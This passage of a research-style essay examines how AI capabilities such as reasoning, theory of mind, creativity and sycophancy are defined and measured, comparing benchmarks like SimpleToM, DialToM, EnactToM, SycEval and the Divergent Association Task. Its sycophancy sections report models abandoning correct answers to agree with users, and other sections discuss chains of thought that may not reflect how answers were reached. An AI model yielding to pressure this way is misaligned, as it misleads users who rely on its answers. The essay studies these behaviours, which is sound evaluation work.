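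A checked proof also meets part of the process definition, because it shows that every step of the finished argument is valid, though someone still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem. The proof doesn't show that the model's chain of thought produced the argument. A mathematician's published proof may also bear little resemblance to how they found it. OpenAI released summaries of the model's attempts for only ten of the 372 results, and Leech and colleagues object to OpenAI calling these summaries "reasoning traces".

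The proofs provide little evidence about robustness, because success on one open problem doesn't show that the model would solve a slightly altered version or solve the same problem again. They also don't test scale in the sense used here. The local smoothing proof covers every dimension, but that is a property of the theorem, not of the model's performance on larger problems. This distinction between the theorem and the model also explains why the proofs don't conflict with Wu and colleagues' result. Lean can certify an argument because it checks every step, whereas a black-box test estimates the model's reliability from a sample of its answers.

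| Definition | Usual measure | Current evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Correct final answers | Share of hard problems solved | Very strong. AI systems have proved long-open conjectures, many with computer-checked proofs. |
| Same answer when irrelevant details change | Share of problems solved in every equivalent version | Mixed, and from models that are no longer the strongest. At high effort, GPT-5.4 was nearly perfect on lines of up to 1,024 people, but a reworded test with 2,048 people cut its accuracy from 94% to 65%. |
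| Success as problems grow | Accuracy at each size | Much better than in 2025 when models reason at length, but the main recent test allows a shortcut, and no finite test can rule out failures at untested sizes. |
| Valid steps that produce the answer | Share of steps that pass a check, and how often changing a step changes the answer | Strong for the validity of finished proofs. Weak for whether the written chain of thought produced the answer. |

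## Theory of mind defined as prediction, action and computation

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, wants and other mental states to others. Psychologists often test it with a false-belief task. In one version, Sally puts a sandwich on the table and leaves the room, and Anne moves it under the couch. The participant has to say where Sally will look for it. The right answer is the table, because Sally doesn't know about the move. A participant who tracked only the sandwich's location would say the couch.

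*Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025) describes a study by Michal Kosinski in which GPT-4 solved 75% of false-belief tasks, about as many as six-year-old children. Other researchers found that small changes to the stories made models fail. Hu and colleagues think researchers disagree about whether models have theory of mind partly because they mean different things by "having" it.

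### Same answers or same computation

Someone who says that a model has theory of mind may be making any of three claims:

- The model's answers match people's.
- The model reaches its answers by the same computation as people.
- That computation is also theory-like. It contains a theory of how beliefs and wants lead to actions, and works backwards from an action to the mental states that best explain it.

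Each claim includes the one before it. Cognitive scientists often express the theory-like version as a probability:

*P*(beliefs, wants | action) ∝ *P*(action | beliefs, wants) × *P*(beliefs, wants)

For example, a man is likely to open an empty fridge if he is hungry and thinks there is food inside, but unlikely to if he knows it is empty. An observer who sees him open it and reasons this way concludes that he is probably hungry and mistaken about what is inside. It isn't settled whether people reason this way. They may instead imagine what they would do in the other person's place, or read mental states more directly from visible cues. If so, a model could use the same computation as people without that computation being theory-like.

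Matching answers can't establish either claim about computation, because different computations can produce the same answers. Hu and colleagues compare false-belief tasks to the mirror test, in which an animal with a red dot on its forehead passes if it touches its forehead after seeing its reflection. A robot could pass without recognising itself if an engineer programmed it to raise its arm to its forehead whenever it detected a red dot.

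Adding more questions doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a program multiplies by looking up answers in a table, and its owner adds the right answer whenever it fails. The program will eventually pass every test anyone has tried without having learned to multiply. A developer could similarly train a model on each published false-belief story that it got wrong.

Wrong answers are ambiguous too. In one altered story, a transparent bag of popcorn has a "chocolate" label. Several models still said that a person looking at it would believe it held chocolate. They may have failed to track what the person could see or to work out what transparency implies. People also do worse on such altered stories, though not as badly as the models did.

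### Evidence about the computation

Behavioural tests are more informative when they keep the principle the same but change the situation, as Hu and colleagues recommend. In the AGENT benchmark, for example, a system may learn from scenes in which a character crosses a bridge instead of walking around a pit. The test scenes then show a character going through a hole in a barrier instead of around it. A system that has learned that people avoid unnecessary effort should handle both, while one that has memorised facts about bridges should fail the test scenes. Success rules out some shortcuts, but it doesn't identify the computation the system used.

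Researchers can also look inside the model. One study found that language models' internal activity contains information about whether a belief in a story is true or false, but a model may contain that information without using it. A more convincing experiment would alter the model's internal representation of Sally's belief without changing the rest of the story, then check whether its prediction of where she will look changes to match.

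A test for a theory-like computation would also have to check that the model uses beliefs and wants together to explain actions. If the model is told that the man at the fridge isn't hungry, it should infer another reason he opened it. Hu and colleagues warn that research into models' internal workings doesn't remove the need for a definition, because researchers must first decide what to look for.

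### Predicting a partner and responding to one

In *Theory of Mind Benchmarks are Broken for Large Language Models*, Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2025) distinguish literal theory of mind, which is predicting what another agent will do, from functional theory of mind, which is adapting one's own behaviour to that agent. They count beliefs, emotions and intentions as abstract descriptions of behaviour, so a false-belief task tests literal theory of mind under their definition.

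In their experiments, the literal measure is the percentage of a partner's moves that the model predicts correctly. The functional measure is regret, or how much the model loses by not playing the best strategy against that partner:

Δ = Σ (*r*\*<sub>*t*</sub> − *r<sub>t</sub>*)

Here *r*\*<sub>*t*</sub> is what the best strategy would earn in round *t*, and *r<sub>t</sub>* is what the model earned.

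Suppose a model plays 100 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that always plays rock. A win adds one point and a loss subtracts one. Always playing paper would score 100 points. A model that plays rock, paper and scissors equally often would score about zero, a regret of about one point per round, even if it correctly predicted rock every time.

Riemer and colleagues found almost exactly this in some models. The opponent played the same move for all 100 rounds, and the researchers asked each model for its predictions separately from its moves. They also calculated the regret each model would have had by acting on its predictions.

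| Player | Correct predictions | Regret per round if it had acted on its predictions | Actual regret per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 96.8% | 0.048 | 0.971 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 92.1% | 0.119 | 0.857 |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 96.7% | 0.050 | 0.542 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled 32B | 63.7% | 0.544 | 0.074 |
| Simple learning program | 97.4% | 0.039 | 0.083 |

Mixtral mispredicted 3.3% of moves. Acting on a wrong prediction leads to a tie or a loss, which is 1.5 points worse than a win on average, so these mistakes should have lowered its score by about 0.05 points per round, but it lost about ten times as much.

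One defence of these models is that playing the three moves equally often is the game's equilibrium strategy, which no opponent can exploit. That strategy is sensible against an unknown or clever opponent, but it gives up nearly all the available points against one that has played rock dozens of times in a row.

The distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, the only reasoning model in the table, had the opposite problem. It played almost perfectly but mispredicted more than a third of its opponent's moves. The program in the last row of the table also plays very well, though it has no concept of an opponent's mind and only records which moves have worked and which moves the opponent has made. DeepSeek's model may likewise have repeated whatever kept winning. Its play was less consistent against partners that reacted to its earlier moves, and in rock-paper-scissors its regret against them rose to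 0.906.

Riemer and colleagues define functional theory of mind by the problem it solves, not the method, so they accept that a system can have it without an explicit model of anyone's mind. This makes their definition useful for deciding whether to let a model work with people, but low regret provides little evidence about whether the model computes as people do. The models in these experiments date from 2023 to early 2025.

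### Different gaps under similar names

Three 2026 studies make comparisons that look similar. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (Saxena, Janzen and Maaß, 2026) uses four benchmarks, including a set of very short stories called SimpleToM. *DialToM* (Yadav, Achananuparp and colleagues, 2026) uses real conversations from counselling, emotional support and charity fundraising. *EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tests teams of AI agents on tasks in a simulated house.

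| Test | What counts as knowing | What counts as using the knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Rock-paper-scissors | Predicting the opponent's move | Choosing a good move in reply |
| SimpleToM | Saying whether a character is aware of a fact | Predicting what the character will do, or judging whether it was reasonable |
| DialToM | Inferring a speaker's mental state from a conversation | Picking how the conversation continues, given only the mental state |
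| EnactToM | Saying what a teammate knows | Completing the task with the teammate |

Predicting someone's behaviour appears on both sides of this table because Riemer and colleagues count it as literal theory of mind, while Saxena and colleagues call it applied and Yadav and colleagues call it functional. A model could close the gap on SimpleToM or DialToM and still play rock-paper-scissors badly, because neither test requires it to choose its own action.

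### Whether newer models close the gap

The October 2026 study by Saxena and colleagues shows how wide the gap between explicit and applied theory of mind can be. In one SimpleToM story, a can of Pringles contains mouldy chips, and Mary picks up the can in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. Llama-3.1-8B correctly answered 99.4% of questions about whether characters like Mary know the hidden fact, but only 28.9% of questions about what they would do next.

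In about 71% of cases, the model predicted that characters would act on information they didn't have. Guessing would have produced this error 50% of the time, because the two options were what the character would do with the information and without it.

Saxena and colleagues consider two explanations. The model may lack the ability to infer a behaviour from a belief, or it may have the ability and fail to use it. To test this, they put the model's own answer about the character's awareness into the prompt before asking for the prediction. Accuracy rose to 63.2%, which suggests that the model had some of the ability but wasn't using it. The reminder may also have helped by hinting that awareness mattered. When they also briefly trained the model on an answered question from the same family of stories, accuracy rose to 69.7%.

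The gap was much smaller on some other benchmarks, and on one it was reversed for one model. Improvements on one measure also didn't always carry over to another. Giving Llama an answered example in the prompt raised its accuracy at predicting behaviour to 66.0%, but lowered its accuracy at judging whether the behaviour was reasonable from 26.2% to 14.0%. All three models in the study were small, with roughly 7 to 20 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to the strongest systems.

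Reasoning models have improved on the older kind of test. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, January 2026) reported near-perfect scores on false-belief tasks for GPT-5, Claude, DeepSeek-R1 and Grok-3-mini. The paper also tested them on newly written stories with small alterations like those GPT-3 had failed on. The models still had trouble with two kinds of alteration. One used a transparent container, and GPT-5 got half marks while the others scored zero. The other placed an object on top of something instead of inside it, so that a returning character would see it at once, and every model scored zero.

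On the other altered stories, Claude scored 100% with extended thinking and 70% without it. De Haan and colleagues conclude that reasoning makes models more reliable at finding answers they could already reach, but doesn't give them a new kind of theory of mind. The samples were small, and the models only had to answer questions about stories.

*To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) found that DeepSeek-R1 and a reasoning version of Qwen3-8B generally did no better on theory-of-mind tasks than their non-reasoning counterparts. On one benchmark, both reasoning models did much better when the researchers removed the multiple-choice options, so the test format may explain part of the disagreement with results more favourable to reasoning models.

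DialToM, by Yadav and colleagues, provides the best evidence that the gap between identifying a speaker's mental state and predicting what comes next can nearly close. GPT-5 identified mental states correctly about 95% of the time but picked the right continuation only 16% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro scored about 98% on the first task and 83% on the second. For the second task, the models received a complete description of the speaker's mental state, so wrong inferences about it can't explain GPT-5's low score.

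But GPT-5's 16% is also below the 25% expected from guessing, so something about the wrong options must have led it to choose them more often than chance. It scored 95% on the counselling items when the wrong options were unrelated conversations. Evidence that the original items have clear answers is limited, because only two experts attempted them. They answered 20 items each and scored 100% and 80%.

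Acting with others remained hard for the models in EnactToM. Each agent has private information, can enter only some rooms and can send only a few messages. Juneja and colleagues ran seven models, including GPT-5.4 and o3, three times on each task. On the hard set, no model completed any task in all three runs, although the models correctly answered 45% of questions about what their teammates knew.

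Those two figures use different standards. A fairer comparison with 45% is the models' average over single runs, which was about 5% of the hard tasks completed. The researchers had also generated the hard set mainly from examples of tasks that models had failed, which explains part of the gap. On the standard set, Gemini-Flash completed 42.5% of the tasks but answered only 27.5% of the questions about its teammates' knowledge. The gap depends on the tasks as well as the model, and none of these studies tested the strongest models of late 2026.

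### Weak planning or missing theory of mind

A model might infer its partner's beliefs correctly and still act badly because it plans poorly. Regret can't distinguish poor planning from wrong inferences about the partner, since it counts every bad move regardless of the cause.

One experiment by Riemer and colleagues supports this objection. They told Llama 3 70B which move its opponent was about to make in rock-paper-scissors, so it had nothing left to predict. Its regret fell from 0.444 to 0.238 points per round, and to 0.153 when the prompt also stressed maximising its reward. It still did worse than the simple learning program, which had to discover everything for itself. Removing the table of payoffs from the prompt lowered regret further, to 0.103. The remaining errors seem to come more from trouble choosing a reply than from failing to understand the opponent.

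Saxena and colleagues found something similar on DynToM, a benchmark about how characters' mental states change over time. Giving the models the correct mental states raised overall accuracy only from 19.7% to 22.0% for Llama and from 35.7% to 42.2% for Qwen-2.5-7B. Having the correct states wasn't enough for these models to reason about how those states changed.

EnactToM partly guards against the objection. Before accepting a task, Juneja and colleagues ran it with every agent's private information revealed to all, and rejected it if the agents failed. Without this check, 51% of the generated tasks were impossible even with full information. They also read 40 failed attempts and attributed 37 to poor coordination over who knew what. In one, an agent opened a fridge but never told the teammates who needed to know.

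However, the check shows that a task is possible, but not that each model tested later could do it with full information. Revealing all the information also removes the need to plan who should send which message, so it makes planning easier as well as theory of mind.

A better experiment would keep the plan the same and vary only how much the model has to work out about its partner. Suppose the model has to meet its partner at the place where the partner will go to fetch a tool. Someone has moved the tool from a drawer to a shelf, but the partner still thinks it is in the drawer. The model should go to the drawer in all three versions of the task:

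| Version | What the prompt tells the model | What a failure here suggests, if the model passes the versions above |
|---|---|---|
| Machine | A robot cart will go to the drawer | Weak planning |
| Belief given | The partner thinks the tool is in the drawer | Trouble getting from a belief to a behaviour |
| Belief hidden | The partner left before someone moved the tool | Trouble working out the belief, or failing to consider it |

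If a model fails only the last version, the evaluator can ask it separately where the partner thinks the tool is. A correct answer would mean the model could work out the belief but didn't use it. The three prompts should be equally long and contain the same number of events. Otherwise, a model might fail the last version only because it has more to keep track of.

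## Working out why definitions agree or disagree

The tool-fetching task changes one thing at a time to separate weak planning from weak theory of mind. Evaluators can use the same approach when two definitions of a capability give conflicting results. A conflict can have at least six causes, and each has its own check:

| Possible cause | Check | Result that points to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| Random error | Run both tests again | Each test disagrees with its own repetition about as much as with the other test |
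| A defective measure | Score a trivial system that lacks the capability | The trivial system scores well |
| A method effect | Swap the formats of the two tests | The results follow the format, not the definition |
| A stricter version of the same definition | Count the cases that pass only one test | Nearly all of them pass the same test |
| Two distinct capabilities | Train a system to do better on one test | The other score stays the same or falls |
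| A word that names no single thing | Compare many tests that share the name, after ruling out the first three causes | They agree no more with each other than with tests of other things, and nobody can explain why they belong together |

Evaluators should first rule out noise and defects in the test, because either can produce results that resemble those of any other cause.

### Random error

Scoring the same answers more than once shows how consistent the scorer is. In *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025) had an AI judge assess the same texts for creativity three times, and its verdicts were consistent only 40% of the time. Two evaluators using this judge could therefore disagree even if they used the same definition.

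Collecting new answers shows how much the model varies. In *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026) collected 20 replies to each prompt in SycEval, a benchmark that measures how often a model gives way when a user objects to its answer. If a model gives way 20% of the time, its most likely reply is still to keep its answer, so a test of only that reply would record no sycophancy. One model behaved differently from the others, so they reran its experiment from the start. No comparison changed by more than one percentage point, which makes chance an unlikely explanation for the difference.

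Repetition can't detect a test that gives the same misleading score every time.

### A creativity test that random words can pass

In the Divergent Association Task, a common test of creativity, people write ten nouns that are as different from each other as possible. A program converts the first seven valid nouns into embeddings and averages the distance between the words in all 21 pairs:

score = 100 × average of (1 − cos(*a*, *b*))

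Here cos(*a*, *b*) is the similarity of two words' embeddings, so unrelated words score higher than related ones. People's scores correlate with their results on other tests of creative thinking, and some language models have outscored people.

Nakajima, Zuiderveld and Pezzelle (2026), in *Beyond Divergent Creativity*, gave the test to 15 models released between 2022 and 2025. They compared the results with two baselines they considered non-creative: a program that picked random nouns from a dictionary database, and the same models prompted to maximise their score on the test. No model family beat the random program at any of the settings tried, and most families scored higher when told to maximise the score than when asked for different words.

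The random program is the more convincing baseline because it uses no creativity, whereas a model might use some to maximise a score. The program scores well because two random nouns usually have little to do with each other. People probably find it hard to produce random nouns, which may be why the test works for them and not for computers.

Nakajima and colleagues tried to repair the test by adding a cue word. The model must list nouns that differ from each other but all relate to the cue. For "unity", Gemini 2.0 Flash's list included "fragmentation", "harmony" and "coalition". A model qualifies if its words are clearly closer to the cues than random words are. The researchers ranked the qualifying models by how much their words differed from each other, and smaller models generally ranked highest.

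The repair excludes the random program, but it may not rank the models correctly. Every model qualified, so the ranking depends entirely on the original distance score. A model can still rise in the ranking by choosing words less related to the cue, as long as it stays clearly above random. The small models' high ranking is therefore weak evidence that they are more creative.

### Measures of creativity that conflict

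Lu and colleagues compared four automatic measures of creativity on texts that they had already labelled creative or uncreative. The measures were:

- the Creativity Index, which estimates how much of a text's wording doesn't appear on the web
- perplexity, which measures how improbable a text's words are according to a language model
- structural repetition, which measures how often a text reuses the same grammatical patterns
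- ratings by an AI judge

In each cell, the average for the creative texts comes first:

| Measure | Film plots | Practical problems | Research papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creativity Index (higher is more creative) | 0.72 vs 0.53 | 0.76 vs 0.75 | 0.71 vs 0.71 |
| Perplexity (higher is more creative) | 7.03 vs 7.36 | 13.98 vs 14.11 | 8.62 vs 8.50 |
| Structural repetition (lower is more creative) | 5.47 vs 6.03 | 6.16 vs 6.15 | 5.68 vs 5.66 |
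| AI judge (higher is more creative) | 2.69 vs 2.02 | 3.02 vs 2.60 | 2.84 vs 2.85 |

None of the measures clearly separated the two groups in all three domains. Perplexity ranked the groups in the wrong order for plots and practical problems, though their scores overlapped so much that the differences mean little. The Creativity Index separated the groups only for plots, and the size of the gap depended on the length of the word sequences it checked. With one collection of reference texts, the gap was 0.22 for five-word sequences and 0.09 when the index averaged over lengths from five to 11 words.

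The labels may partly explain the disagreement. Lu and colleagues counted human-written plots as creative and AI-written ones as uncreative, so a measure could succeed on plots by detecting AI writing. For research, they matched papers on soundness and presentation, then used acceptance by a conference as the sign of creativity. When annotators chose the more creative text in a sample of pairs, they agreed with the labels 73% of the time.

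In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) compared two measures on 200 short stories, half by people and half by five AI models. An AI judge, Llama 3.3, rated each story on 11 qualities, and the researchers computed each story's perplexity. Perplexity correlated negatively with all 11 ratings, and moderately so with originality and novelty. If originality means unexpected wording, its ratings should have risen with perplexity.

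Judging by human ratings, neither measure seems to capture what people mean by originality. The researchers collected 441 evaluations from 115 people, about two per story. Perplexity correlated only weakly, and negatively, with these ratings. This is unsurprising, because a string of random words would have very high perplexity. Perplexity therefore fails the same check as the word-distance test.

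The judge had a different defect, a preference for AI-written stories. It gave all of them 5 out of 5 for originality, while the human-written ones averaged 4.68. People rated the two groups almost equally, at 3.18 and 3.13. If the AI stories also had more predictable wording, the judge's preference would explain part of the negative correlation. Among the AI stories alone, the correlation did become very weakly positive for the qualities on which their ratings varied. But it stayed mostly negative among the human-written stories, so the preference can't be the whole explanation.

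The human ratings have a weakness too. Most of the raters were native Italian speakers, and Gemini 3 Pro had translated the human-written stories into Italian. Any rater who read a translation was judging partly AI-written text, which might have hidden a real difference between the groups.

### Conflicts caused by the prompt

Changing a test's format can show whether a result depends on it. Formats can differ in small details of the prompt or in larger ways. One large difference, between multiple-choice and open questions, may explain some of the agreement in Desai and colleagues' study.

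SycEval compared objections that arrive before a model answers with ones that arrive afterwards. On mathematics problems, early objections produced more sycophancy (61.75% versus 56.52%), which SycEval attributed to timing. Gupta and colleagues noticed that the early objections also always named a particular answer, while the two mildest kinds of late objection only said that the model was wrong. The original comparison therefore couldn't separate the effect of timing from the effect of naming an answer.

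They added the missing condition, a late objection that names an answer, and measured how often the model's final answer matched the user's. These are the changes in percentage points:

| Model and format | Naming an answer (timing fixed) | Objecting early (naming fixed) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, multiple-choice | +45.7 | −14.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, multiple-choice | +48.9 | −33.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, multiple-choice | +14.1 | +20.2 |
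| Llama-3.1-8B, open questions | +26.8 | −14.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, open questions | +15.1 | +5.7 (could be chance) |

When both early and late objections named an answer, the early ones had less effect in three of the five cases, the opposite of the published result. The effect of naming an answer is partly automatic, because a model is unlikely to adopt an answer that nobody has mentioned. This doesn't affect the timing comparison, since both of its conditions name one.

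The position of a formatting instruction also mattered. Benchmarks often include an instruction to reply with only a letter so that a program can grade the answer. Gupta and colleagues moved this instruction from the objection to the original question. On the same 36 questions, Qwen2.5-3B then gave way 19.0 points more often and Qwen3-4B 7.8 points less often. A detail unrelated to sycophancy could therefore change which of two models looks more sycophantic.

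These experiments used small open models, so the size of the effects may not carry over to stronger ones. The original comparison's flaw is in its prompts, so it affects any model tested with them.

The wording of a question can also affect an AI judge's verdicts. When Lu and colleagues asked whether a solution was unconventional instead of whether it was conventional, about 20% of the judge's verdicts contradicted its earlier ones. An evaluator can detect this by asking the judge both versions of the question about the same answers.

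### Stricter versions of one definition

When one definition is a stricter version of another, nearly all the disputed cases are ones that the looser definition counts and the stricter one excludes, as happened with Young's classifiers on sycophancy hints.

SycEval uses two definitions of sycophancy, one nested inside the other by design. The broad one counts any change of answer under pressure, including from wrong to right, while the strict one counts only changes from right to wrong. The broad rate depends partly on how many questions the model got wrong at first, because each wrong answer is one the model could change to a right answer under pressure.

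Using only the broad definition can hide where an effect comes from. In another experiment by Gupta and colleagues, moving a formatting instruction lowered Llama-3.1-8B's rate under that definition by 5.1 points. The model's rate of abandoning right answers fell much further, from 54.7% to 42.8%, while its rate of correcting wrong ones barely changed. The researchers recommend reporting the two kinds of change separately.

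### Training on one definition and testing another

If two tests are reliable and still disagree, they may measure different capabilities. A weak correlation across models is only indirect evidence of this, because models differ in many ways. A more direct check is to train one model to do better on the first test and see whether its score on the second also changes. If both scores rise, they probably have a common cause. If only the first rises, success on the first test doesn't require whatever the second measures.

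Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, did this for the faithfulness of chains of thought. They used six measures of two kinds. Five are "contextual", meaning that they examine the text the model reads and writes. Four of these alter the chain of thought and record how much the probability of the original answer drops:

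- Early Answering cuts the reasoning short.
- Adding Mistake inserts an error.
- Filler Token replaces the reasoning with meaningless symbols.
- Paraphrasing rewords part of the reasoning without changing its meaning.

The first three changes should lower the probability of the original answer if the answer depends on the reasoning. Paraphrasing should leave that probability unchanged, so the best score is zero. The fifth contextual measure compares the words in the question that influenced the answer with those that influenced the reasoning. The sixth measure, which is "parametric", tries to erase the knowledge behind one reasoning step from the model, then checks whether the answer changes.

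Sun and colleagues had each model write several chains of thought for every question. They picked the most and least faithful according to one measure, trained the model on them, and tested it on all six measures. They left out tests based on hints because Young had shown how much the results depend on the classifier. For Llama-3.1-8B on a set of science questions, the four measures that alter the reasoning gave these scores:

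| Trained on | Early Answering | Adding Mistake | Filler Token | Paraphrasing (best is 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No measure | 0.121 | 0.097 | 0.155 | −0.022 |
| Early Answering | 0.148 | 0.122 | 0.154 | −0.004 |
| Adding Mistake | 0.119 | 0.191 | 0.163 | −0.038 |
| Filler Token | 0.167 | 0.138 | 0.179 | −0.011 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.150 | 0.097 | 0.175 | −0.012 |

Training on Adding Mistake nearly doubled the score on that metric but left Early Answering almost unchanged and made Paraphrasing worse. Training on Filler Token improved Early Answering more than training on Early Answering did.

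Across three models, two datasets and two training methods, training on one of these four measures improved another in 96 of 144 cases. If training had no effect on the other measures, about half would have improved by chance, so the measures seem related but not interchangeable. The connection between contextual and parametric measures was stronger. Training on a contextual measure improved the parametric one in 40 of 48 cases, and training on the parametric measure improved contextual ones in 47 of 55.

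Sun and colleagues suggest that Adding Mistake and Paraphrasing conflict because Adding Mistake rewards a model for reacting to changes, while Paraphrasing rewards it for ignoring them. Paraphrasing got worse in 8 of the 12 cases where they trained on Adding Mistake. That alone is weak evidence of a conflict, since chance would produce at least eight declines about one time in five.

A general improvement in ability could also raise several scores at once. On the science questions, every trained model became more accurate. But on a set of logic questions, training on one of the four measures improved another in 51 of 72 cases, even though average accuracy hardly changed. Better accuracy therefore can't explain all of the shared improvement.

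Sun and colleagues recommend the parametric measure as a training target because its gains carried over most consistently. But the measure may be defective. Sun's doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), which includes this study, cites evidence that erasing irrelevant or scrambled text can also change the parametric score substantially. A measure of faithfulness shouldn't respond to those erasures. As with the random-word program, a trivial substitute gets results it shouldn't. Sun recommends treating the measures as a family rather than as interchangeable.

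### Three measures of sycophancy during training

Developers' ordinary training can serve as a rough version of the same check. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) followed three open models from base version to final version. Between those versions, developers train the models on examples of good answers (instruction tuning) and then on pairs of preferred and rejected answers (preference training).

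Yang and colleagues measured sycophancy in three ways at each stage. For SycEval, they used the strict definition. The Perez tests measure how often the model agrees with a user's stated opinion on politics, philosophy or language research. ELEPHANT measures flattery and excessive tact in personal advice, such as validating the user's feelings or avoiding direct guidance.

These are the sycophancy rates of the base model and of the same model after instruction tuning:

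| Measure | SmolLM3 3B | OLMo 3 7B | Tülu 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval | 65.9% → 53.4% | 78.4% → 60.5% | 59.0% → 50.9% |
| Perez | 71.4% → 91.8% | 71.6% → 79.6% | 72.1% → 84.8% |
| ELEPHANT | 41.2% → 76.6% | 52.9% → 83.9% | 47.5% → 74.5% |

SycEval fell in all three models while the other two measures rose. Whether this part of training appears to make models more sycophantic therefore depends on the definition.

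One explanation is that training made the models more agreeable and their answers more stable. Base models may change their answers for many reasons, and SycEval counts any change from right to wrong after an objection, whatever its cause. An evaluator could test this by replacing the objection with a neutral request to answer again. If base models abandon right answers almost as often after that request, their SycEval scores reflect instability more than sycophancy.

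The base results are also less reliable than the later ones because base models often wrote malformed answers. Yang and colleagues filtered these out, but the remaining answers may not be typical. The comparison can also hide changes between the two points. SmolLM3's SycEval rate dropped to 24.5% during an intermediate stage of training, then more than doubled during instruction tuning, so instruction tuning didn't cause the fall.

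The three measures agreed much better on whether preference training is the main cause of sycophancy, the question Yang and colleagues set out to answer. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. Definitions that lead to opposite conclusions on one question can therefore support the same conclusion on another. However, all three models were small, and some of their instruction-tuning examples came from AI models that had already gone through preference training, so it may have contributed indirectly.

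### Composite concepts

Low agreement between two measures is a fault only if both are supposed to reflect the same underlying thing. Some concepts combine different things. The Apgar score, for example, summarises a newborn's condition shortly after birth. A clinician gives zero, one or two points each for heart rate, breathing, muscle tone, reflexes and skin colour, then adds them up. These signs often worsen together in a sick baby, but the score doesn't depend on them doing so. A baby can have a strong heartbeat and poor muscle tone, and the clinician needs to know both.

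In a test of 20 addition problems, each problem provides evidence of the same ability, so a problem that doesn't correlate with the others is suspect, and removing it changes little. By contrast, removing breathing from the Apgar score would change what the score means.

A common definition of creativity in psychology has two parts. An idea must be both new and appropriate. Nakajima and colleagues found that these parts tend to trade off in their cue-word test. Smaller models gave more varied words, larger ones gave more relevant words, and no model family was best at both. This trade-off doesn't make either part a bad measure of creativity.

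A composite measure still needs a sensible rule for combining its parts. Suppose one answer scores 90 for novelty and 10 for appropriateness, and another scores 50 for both. Both average 50, though the first may be close to nonsense. Requiring a minimum score on each part avoids this, but the evaluator has to justify the minimum.

Evaluators could misuse the idea of a composite by applying it to any set of unrelated tests. To prevent this, they should explain why the parts belong together before seeing the correlations. The signs in the Apgar score belong together because each reveals something about whether the baby is coping outside the womb. If nobody can give a comparable explanation for a set of AI tests, and the tests don't correlate, their shared name probably doesn't refer to any single thing. Evaluators should then report each result under a narrower name.

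### Why definitions agree

Agreement between two tests also has several possible causes:

| Possible cause | Check | Result that points to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| A shared concept | Use different formats, and add tests of other capabilities | The tests still agree, and agree less with tests of other capabilities |
| A shared format or scorer | Change the format or scorer of one test | The agreement weakens |
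| General ability | Compare models of similar overall strength, or subtract each model's average score | The agreement weakens |

A shared scorer is an easily overlooked reason that definitions might agree. Yang and colleagues' three benchmarks have different questions, but OpenAI models judged the answers to all of them, so a bias common to those judges could contribute to the agreement about preference training. To guard against this kind of problem when rating models' personalities, Contreras didn't let AI judges rate models from their own developer and used human ratings as the main standard, since AI judges may share biases with the models they rate.

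Variants of one measure can also agree without confirming that it works. Nakajima and colleagues scored their cue-word test with four kinds of embedding. Three of them ranked the models in nearly the same order, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.96, while the fourth gave a largely unrelated ranking. The ranking therefore depends little on which of the three an evaluator picks. But all three measure distance between words, so their agreement isn't evidence that distance is a good sign of creativity.

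To test whether general ability explains the agreement between definitions, an evaluator can subtract each model's average score across all the tests and see which correlations remain. *EviDial* (2026) applies this method to depression assessment, comparing five protocols on nine symptoms. Subtracting each participant's mean lowered the average correlation between different symptoms under the same protocol from 0.309 to −0.069, while the correlation for the same symptom under different protocols fell only from 0.738 to 0.620. General differences between participants therefore explained most of the agreement between different symptoms, but little of the agreement about the same symptom.

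The method needs a broad set of tests with comparable scales. With only two tests, subtracting the average forces their correlation to −1, because one score is always as far above the average as the other is below it. With more tests, subtracting the average still lowers the correlations somewhat.

### Repairing, splitting or keeping both

Evaluators should repair a measure if a trivial system can pass it, if its scorer is inconsistent, or if its prompts vary something unrelated to the definition. They should do this before drawing any conclusion about the concept, because the repair may remove the conflict. For SycEval, the repair is to name an answer in both conditions. A repaired measure needs the same checks as the original because it may have a new fault, as the cue-word test may.

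If both measures are sound but respond differently to training, the evaluator should split the concept and give each part its own name and score. Abandoning a correct answer and flattering someone who asks for advice are good candidates for this, provided that the neutral-request check shows SycEval isn't mainly measuring instability. Averaging the two scores would be misleading, because a fall in one could cancel out a rise in the other and hide a large change in behaviour.

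Both definitions can reasonably share one name when they are parts of a justified composite, or when one is a stricter version of the other and users need different levels of strictness. For example, a medical service might count a failure every time the system abandons a right answer, while a company testing a tutoring chatbot might also want to know how often the chatbot accepts a valid correction.

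Sometimes the checks can't establish why the definitions agree or disagree, perhaps because only a few models are available or nobody can train them. The evaluator can then report both results and say which causes remain possible. For the newest commercial models, outsiders can usually repeat tests, swap formats and try trivial baselines, but they rarely have the access to run the training check.

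## Several definitions compared with one chosen benchmark

Finding, running and diagnosing several definitions takes a lot of work. An evaluator could avoid most of it by choosing one good benchmark in advance and reporting only its score.

### What several definitions add

Someone who looks at a single benchmark can miss that the ranking of models reverses under another definition of the capability. For example, a company that saw only the accuracy scores on AA-Omniscience wouldn't know how often the leading model guesses when it doesn't know the answer.

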